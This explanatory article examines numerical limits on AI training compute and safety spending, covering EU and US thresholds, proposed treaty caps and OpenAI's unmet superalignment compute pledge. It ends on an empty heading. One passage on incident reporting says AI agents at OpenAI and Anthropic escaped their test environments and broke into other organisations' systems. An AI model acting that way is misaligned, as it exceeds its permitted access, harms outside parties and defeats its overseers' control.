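# Numerical Limits on AI Training Compute and Safety Spending: Do They Hold Without Enforcement?

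## What is a numerical ceiling, and when has it held?

A numerical limit on AI development is a rule or promise that sets a figure for how much of something a developer may or must use in building AI systems. The figure usually concerns compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Some limits are laws, some are clauses in researchers' draft treaties, and some are voluntary company pledges. Interest in them grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed ways to do this within one country, including several numerical limits.

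Training compute isn't dangerous in itself, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using it as a first filter. It rises roughly with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Heim and Koessler also call it an imperfect proxy for risk and say it should not be the only basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take.

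### Counting the operations

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a rate: the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip with a rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

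Chips in a real training run never work at full speed for long, because they wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps to finish. So the usual formula has four factors:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on measuring compute for the EU's AI Act puts the peak rate of an Nvidia H100 close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the common 16-bit number format. It estimates that chips achieve 20% to 60% of their peak rate in practice. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a narrower range of 30% to 50% for large training runs.

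A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% of that rate, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take 58 days at 20% and 19 days at 60%. Clusters of this size already exist. According to the Joint Research Centre, xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024.

Anyone who knows a model's design can estimate its training compute a second way, by multiplying the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text from which a language model learns), then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Across 23 estimates, however, the Joint Research Centre found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and it suggests that regulators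 allow a margin of error. A gap of that size seems harmless where the number only decides who must file a report. It matters more where the number is a prohibition, because a developer with a reason to go as far as the rule permits will stop just short of the limit, where a factor of 1.4 can determine whether it has complied.

### Caps, floors and triggers

A cap is a number that a developer may not exceed, and a floor is a number that it must at least reach. A trigger threshold is a number that a developer may lawfully exceed, but duties begin there. The figure of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act is a trigger. A company may train a larger model so long as it notifies the Commission, tests the model and carries out the other duties that follow. News reports often confuse triggers with caps. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*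 (2025), has one of each. Its trigger would put training runs above 10^22 FLOP under international monitoring, and its cap would forbid further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, an amount of compute that the cluster in the example above would use in 42 minutes.

A cap can also apply to hardware instead of a training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) contrasts caps on total operations with caps on the capacity one actor may own. Its example of a capacity cap is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which allows five H100s or sixteen A100s. An owner at that limit can still accumulate operations for as long as the chips last, though reaching 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization would take nearly 1,600 years.

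A ceiling can also be set as either an absolute number or a share. An absolute cap on operations stays fixed as the number of chips grows, so it tightens every year relative to what developers could do. A cap set as a share of compute rises with the total. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the stock of compute quadruples each year. Under that assumption, a company that may devote only 5% of its compute to capabilities R&D (the research and training that make models more capable) will after two years be devoting the equivalent of 80% of its initial compute to it. A cap on the share slows such a company a great deal at first, but less over time in absolute terms.

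Numbers for safety spending are normally floors. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. Together, these floors create an unstated ceiling, because they leave at most 5% for capabilities R&D. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes, compute that goes to safety cannot also serve customers or advance the frontier, so a floor under one use of a fixed budget is also a ceiling on all the other uses combined. For an emergency pause, the AI Futures Project proposes raising the customer floor to 100%, which lowers the ceiling on every other use to zero.

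A safety floor puts a ceiling on the other uses combined, so a company can choose which of them to cut. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts with a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. A safety floor of 25% on its own would let that company raise capability research to 60% by cutting its share for customers to 15%, or to as much as 75% by no longer serving customers. The ceiling also depends on a fixed budget, because a company that promises a set sum of money for safety can keep that promise, raise more capital and spend all of the new money on capabilities. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), enforcing any such split depends on a meaningful distinction between serving customers, safety research and capability research.

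The AI Futures Project does not propose a maximum on safety spending. Every safety number in its post is a minimum. Others may have suggested a maximum, but it is hard to see what purpose it would serve. The closest thing to a reason for one is the worry that companies might label capability work as safety work. To address this, the group proposes starting with a minimum of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raising it later.

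### What it means for a limit to hold

Suppose a government has promised to keep its deficit below 3% of national income, as members of the European Union have. During a recession the deficit reaches 5%, and the authority in charge accepts that an escape clause (a provision that suspends the limit in stated circumstances) applies. The government has complied legally, because the authority found no breach, but its deficit is still over the numerical limit. Legal and numerical compliance are both reasonable things to count, but they can give quite different results, so a claim that a limit "works" means little unless the author says which one they counted.

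With training compute, the gap can open even without an escape clause, because the measured figure depends partly on which operations the authority decides to count. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer might use 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model on synthetic data that took another 0.3 × 10^26 to generate. An explanatory recital of the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards the total, which would put this developer over the cap. The Joint Research Centre recommends leaving it out when the developer could reuse the data for other models, in which case the developer would be under the cap. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, leaving out later fine-tuning as well. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the question of which activities to count as unresolved because there is no standard method.

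A limit can also go unbroken without restraining anyone. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a cap at sixteen times the size of today's largest run would go unbroken for two years even if every developer meant to ignore it. Compliance is evidence of restraint only once the limit binds, meaning that developers could exceed it and would gain something by doing so. If a developer stays under a cap only because it lacks chips, the cap isn't restraining it.

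Some proposed limits are not yet specific enough to be kept or broken. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on developers to commit to common limits until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he named no initial figure or starting date.

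### From publicity to physical control

Verification means using more than a party's own word to find out whether it kept a limit. Enforcement is whatever prevents a breach or leaves the party worse off for committing one. People confuse the two because the milder forms of enforcement consist of little more than finding breaches and telling others about them.

Publicity is the weakest of these. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publicly grades AI companies, but a bad grade only slightly harms a company's reputation. It is also difficult to shame a company for missing a target that was never defined. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the companies' safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

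Disclosure goes a step further, since the company must report its own figures and can face consequences for false ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. An independent audit provides that oversight. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme in which cloud providers would calculate each customer's FLOP from the four factors in the formula above and report the figures twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. An audit only reveals a breach, so enforcing the ceiling takes a further step.

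The penalty for breaking a limit may be a fine. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can impose fines for general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the trade publication PPC Land explains in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that knows the maximum fine may decide that the model is worth paying it. Between states there is usually nobody to levy a fine, so if one side breaks the limit, the other retaliates by no longer keeping it.

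Under automatic correction, a breach triggers a cut or a repayment without a political decision by a minister or regulator. The idea comes from budget law. It would transfer fairly easily to limits on shares. For example, a company that used 8% of its compute for capabilities in one quarter, against a cap of 5%, would get 2% in the next. It would work poorly for a cap on a single training run, because a later cut can't undo the breach once the model exists. An order to delete the model would not reach copies already outside the company or erase what the developers learned.

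Physical controls try to make a breach impossible. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility and each facility's operator can cut power to all the chips there from a single point. Other designs would restrict how fast chips compute or exchange data. Koopmanschap and Barten think the power switch would work as a last resort, but they examine only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. Experts disagree about whether subtler hardware mechanisms could be made reliable enough for rival states to depend on. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

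This order is only rough, and a heavy fine that no authority dares to impose may well have less effect than a bad headline. AI limits are too new to show which forms work, so much of the evidence has to come from public finance, where governments have limited their own deficits and debts for decades and the figures are public. Like AI companies, governments often write the limits they must obey. The comparison is weakest on what happens after a breach, because a government can pay down its debt in later years, but nobody can undo a completed training run.

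## What numerical limits on training compute exist or have been proposed?

Four legal texts have set numerical thresholds for training compute: the EU's AI Act, a United States executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and state laws in California and New York. Crossing any of these thresholds triggers duties for the developer, so measuring compliance means checking whether developers perform those duties. The caps discussed below, which would forbid training above a certain size, are all proposals.

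### The European threshold

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI use two compute thresholds. The lower one helps determine which models the rules cover. It is 10^23 FLOP for a model that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of a Commission announcement from August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all companies that develop such models and put them on the European market ("providers" in the Act) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

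The higher number is 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents as examples. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the number as posing systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, lists the factors the Commission should weigh when designating such a model, including the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools.

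A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. It must also evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). If the provider does not comply, the Commission can impose the fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover described earlier, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The 7% maximum given in some news reports applies to practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

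The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for neglecting them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Do providers perform the duties?

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so any count of the models above 10^25 FLOP is an estimate. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website with briefings on AI regulation, put the number at 12 in April 2026, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* put it above 30 a month later. The site credits both figures to Epoch AI. Developers are unlikely to have finished 18 such models in a month, so the two figures probably count different things, and neither deserves much weight. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within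 months. This is easy to believe, since the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would pass it in less than three days.

It isn't publicly known whether all the providers of these models have notified the Commission. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page of questions and answers, confirms that the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, has received information from providers since 2025, and says that most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duties. It doesn't give the number of notifications or name the models. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Outsiders could use such a list to compare the models the Commission knows about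 with independent estimates of which models exceed the threshold.

During the first year, the AI Office relied on talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It says it still prefers these and will use its formal powers where they aren't enough. It took its first formal step within a month of those powers taking effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Publishing a summary is one of the simplest duties in the Act, but a year after it began to apply to new models, more than 30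 companies had still not complied, or had at least given the AI Office reason to ask.

Accounts of these requests differ slightly. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that their title was "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, is probably closer to the documents. He also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties that apply only to them.

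The duty to report serious incidents had its first real test in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that both companies had filed incident reports. She added that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and had just sent the two companies more questions (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also thought that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This duty is therefore hard to judge, because a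 company can report every incident it knows of and still leave the regulator badly informed.

Published accounts up to late November 2026 mention no fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from that month in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement. They wanted the Commission's requests for information to be followed by evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market, which suggests that this had not yet happened. Enforcement had begun only four months earlier, so the absence of fines is weak evidence about whether the Commission will ever impose them. The AI Office's capacity may be a bigger constraint. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

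The letter also notes that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including their compute figures. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption and therefore most of the extra duties. Two accepted ways of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so both honest and dishonest providers could report that figure.

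Article 51 also allows the Commission to change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require the EU to pass the Act again. Bertuzzi reports that experts and national governments have urged an update because the threshold reflects the technology of 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. A higher threshold would spare the AI Office from supervising dozens of ordinary models, but it would also release some providers from their duties just as the Commission was starting to enforce them.

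### The American thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a federal threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European one. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A company that trained or planned to train a model above either threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights (the parameters that result from training), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and size.

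The order set no penalty of its own but relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which someone who wilfully withholds required information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The threshold had lasted less than fifteen months when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. He did not need Congress's approval to do so.

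California adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so the statute settles part of the dispute about what to count. Most of the duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

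New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

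In both states, a developer that crosses 10^26 operations must also meet the revenue condition before the main duties apply. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very large model and have far fewer duties than an established company. The EU threshold has no revenue condition and is also lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's extra duties but not under either state's.

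### The proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI and found that only four specify a compute threshold. The first is the draft treaty introduced earlier, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task). The second is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The figures in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the last column, which shows how long the earlier example's cluster of 100,000 chips would take to reach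 each cap.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required from | Training forbidden above | Maximum processing speed | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP | none | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP | none | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 289 days |
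| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 289 days |

The second row is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, and that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a threshold for oversight than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten classed it as a strict cap. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so this reading may well reflect what Al Ramiah and colleagues intended.

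Like the capacity caps described earlier, a speed limit only slows the accumulation of operations. If regulators applied Miotti's limit to a training cluster, it would allow about 10,000 H100s, which would take almost eight years at 40% utilization to reach 10^27 FLOP. In practice, the speed limit would then be the stricter of his two caps. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher. A speed limit can also apply to a finished model. Aguirre (2025, Chapter 8) describes chips that would stop a model from running faster than a regulator allows.

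MIRI's draft would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and the parties could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The cap is still low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times that much compute. A company could train a model with ten times the compute MIRI would allow and still not need a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposals.

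### Why the caps differ by a factor of a thousand

The MIRI, Miotti and Aguirre proposals have a similar structure. Each requires developers to have permission or supervision above one compute threshold, and bans training above a second threshold a hundred times higher. MIRI's thresholds are a thousand times lower than those in the other two proposals.

MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that can automate AI research. Companies use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, to forecast a large model's performance from smaller experiments. But how well a model predicts text doesn't directly show whether it can do something like design a weapon or carry out a research project. The formulas also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, and both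 are improving quickly.

This uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, so modest differences in how much risk people accept lead to very different caps. Suppose someone believes that the dangerous amount lies between 10^24 and 10^29 FLOP and is equally likely to fall in each of the five factors of ten in that range. A cap of 10^27 would leave a 60% chance that developers could legally reach the dangerous amount. A cap of 10^25 would leave a 20% chance, and a cap of 10^24 would leave none. Someone who thinks the range starts at 10^27 would see no safety benefit in a lower cap. In this invented example, two careful people using the same method could choose caps that differ by a factor of a thousand.

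MIRI favors a cautious cap because setting it too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would mean giving up useful technology, which MIRI acknowledges would be a large loss. It also thinks that today's best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there are signs that AI is speeding up research inside these companies. If today's models are that close, a cap well above them would leave room to develop the dangerous abilities that the treaty should prevent.

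MIRI's proposed limit is also low partly to allow for AI progress while an agreement is negotiated. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, though it believes the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

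Other considerations favour a higher cap, but MIRI gives them less weight. A very low threshold would catch people who don't intend to do frontier work, so MIRI starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which it considers out of reach for hobbyists. Large runs are also easier to monitor than small ones. Someone worried about unemployment might want a cap that stops all progress beyond current models, but MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and would allow better models if it knew how much better was safe. Because it doesn't know, it chose a number below the frontier. Its proposal allows the parties to revise the thresholds, and MIRI says it isn't attached to these particular figures.

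### Is compute a good enough measure of risk?

The main objection to all these numbers, which Heim and Koessler concede, is that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability if one has better data or a better algorithm. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or get better answers by letting it compute for longer in use, and researchers understand much less well how ability grows with these kinds of compute. MIRI lists all of these weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1, its own example of a near-frontier model, falls below the EU Act's threshold at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the law wouldn't presume that it poses systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate it on other grounds.

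The objection is stronger against a cap than against a trigger. If a harmless model exceeds a trigger, the developer loses some time on notifications and tests, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from having the model. If a dangerous model falls below a trigger, a regulator with the power to designate it can still act, but one that falls below a cap is allowed unless another rule covers it.

Defenders of compute limits mostly accept that compute is a rough proxy, but argue that the obvious alternative, a limit on dangerous abilities, comes too late. A developer can measure what a model can do only once it exists, and a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain by then. A company that estimates its compute in advance is unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers that the testers haven't thought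 of. They would use tests of general ability to adjust the compute threshold over time, while keeping the limit itself on compute.

This is a good reply, but a number can be measurable in advance without tracking risk. MIRI tries to address this by also restricting the other ingredients of AI ability. Its treaty would ban research into better training algorithms, and inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods that predate the agreement. If these restrictions worked, compute would be the main remaining variable and would predict ability much better than it does now. MIRI still calls the result a gamble. It would be betting that 10^24 FLOP with existing methods is too little for a superintelligence, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with illegally developed methods.

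The other part of the reply is that compute is hard to hide. Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and difficult to produce. Software crosses borders easily, but large numbers of advanced chips have to be manufactured and housed somewhere. He thinks inspectors could count and audit compute with little ambiguity once good rules exist, which is optimistic given current disagreements about what to count.

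Violations that take less compute are easier to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is conspicuous, but a cap that high might permit a dangerous model. MIRI's lower cap reduces that risk, but a violator could exceed it with far less hardware. MIRI would therefore require any group of more than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. It calculates that 16 of these chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming each sustains about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that rate, they would need five years. A run that long might attract attention, but MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of this size.

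## What has been promised for AI safety spending, and was it delivered?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, or getting a superintelligence to do what people intend. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would lead it with head of alignment Jan Leike. The company hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

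Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. People who knew the team's work say it never got close to a fifth of the company's compute, though OpenAI had worded the promise so loosely that it's hard to say how much compute the company had committed to.

### What the team received

The most detailed account is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article that draws on about six anonymous sources. These sources said that the Superalignment team's allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and between reviews researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said that the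 shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman got his job back and Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

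These people may well have been disappointed by how the team ended, so their account calls for some caution. But they also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. (Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.) Leike said part of this publicly, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

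OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It also did not immediately respond to Quartz, whose *OpenAI didn't keep promises made to its AI safety team, report says* repeats Kahn's findings and adds no sources of its own. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and arguing for putting more effort into testing models under development than into theories of how to make future ones safe. Kahn's account of their reply does not mention the 20%. In April 2025, CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that it had asked several AI companies, including OpenAI, how much of their compute went to safety research, and that none gave a number.

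OpenAI's leaders still decide which researchers get compute. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those who didn't work on language models often received too few or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still took up most of OpenAI's compute. Neither claim is specifically about safety teams, but a safety team that depends on the same executives will get a promised share of compute only if they choose to honour the promise.

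### How much compute did OpenAI promise?

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source said it could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The 1% or 2% was the source's example of a possible schedule, not a measurement of what the team received.

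The readings of 20% and 5% a year roughly match two meanings of "compute". If it means chips, OpenAI promised the use of a fifth of the chips it had secured by mid-2023, for four years. If it means a number of operations, such as all those the chips could perform in one year, OpenAI promised a fifth of that number, spread over four years. In the table, 100% is the number of operations that OpenAI's July 2023 chips could perform in a year. The last column assumes that OpenAI's stock of compute quadruples each year, as in the economic model from the first section.

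| Reading of the promise | First year | All four years | Fourth-year amount as a share of OpenAI's total compute when that year begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 20% | 80% | 0.3% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 20% | 0.08% |
| 1% or 2% a year, and the rest in the fourth | 1% or 2% | 20% | 0.2% to 0.3% |

The totals differ by a factor of four, and the first-year amounts by a factor of up to twenty. A budget that never came close to 20% would break the promise under the reading that promises the most, but might be enough under the others.

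The last column shows how much the words "to date" matter. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had already secured, so safety's share of its total compute would have shrunk even if the company had kept the promise. On the same assumption about growth, by July 2026 giving safety research all of OpenAI's chips for little more than a day would have fulfilled the entire promise on the 5% reading. Press accounts often leave out "to date". Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* describes a promise to use 20% of OpenAI's computing power on safety research, which would have been a far bigger commitment.

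OpenAI could still claim to have kept its promise. The four years don't end until July 2027, and it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work outside the Superalignment team. But compute that arrives late does less for safety. In the economic model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so early research protects against more of the danger. Of the three schedules, the one with most of the compute in the last year is therefore the worst for safety.

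### The call for a third

In October 2023, a group of prominent researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI R&D funding on safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

A later version of the paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), addressed the call to "major tech companies and public funders" and described a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The comparison is loose, since a company that divided its whole R&D budget between safety and capabilities could meet the target and still spend twice as much on capabilities. The paper's idea of safety is also broader than that of OpenAI's pledge, and includes both alignment and tools to detect and defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks,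 biological threats and influence campaigns.

This target has had little visible effect. None of the four legal texts in the previous section sets a minimum share for safety, and the best public figure from a company is far below a third. According to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), Hinton doubted that companies would set aside a third of their compute by choice, but thought they might not object to a rule for everyone, because "it would be equally difficult for all of them".

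### What companies devote to safety now

The best public figure comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics on its own research, including how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If we treat compute and money as interchangeable, that is less than a fifth of what the researchers had called for. The estimate is Anthropic's own and covers a single week, which may not be typical, though the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

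At least one news report, Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, misreported the number, saying that Anthropic dedicates between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring. As EconoTimes explains, the 12% is a separate measurement, the share of R&D compute that went to research done by AI. The 6% is also a share of R&D compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing resources would be smaller.

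A count of staff gives an even lower share. When the companies declined to provide figures, the Bloomberg columnist whose article appeared in Mint asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for security flaws in return for bounties, but it probably missed others because public profiles are incomplete. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures.

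In 2026 OpenAI gave another 20% figure, with a new meaning. It introduced a system in which AI agents watch other models for signs of misbehaviour, and estimated that this monitoring can add 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to the problem, although the article explains that the figure isn't a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If the monitored work took 30% of a company's compute, monitoring it would take an amount equal to another 6% of the company's total.

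### Why the share is hard to pin down

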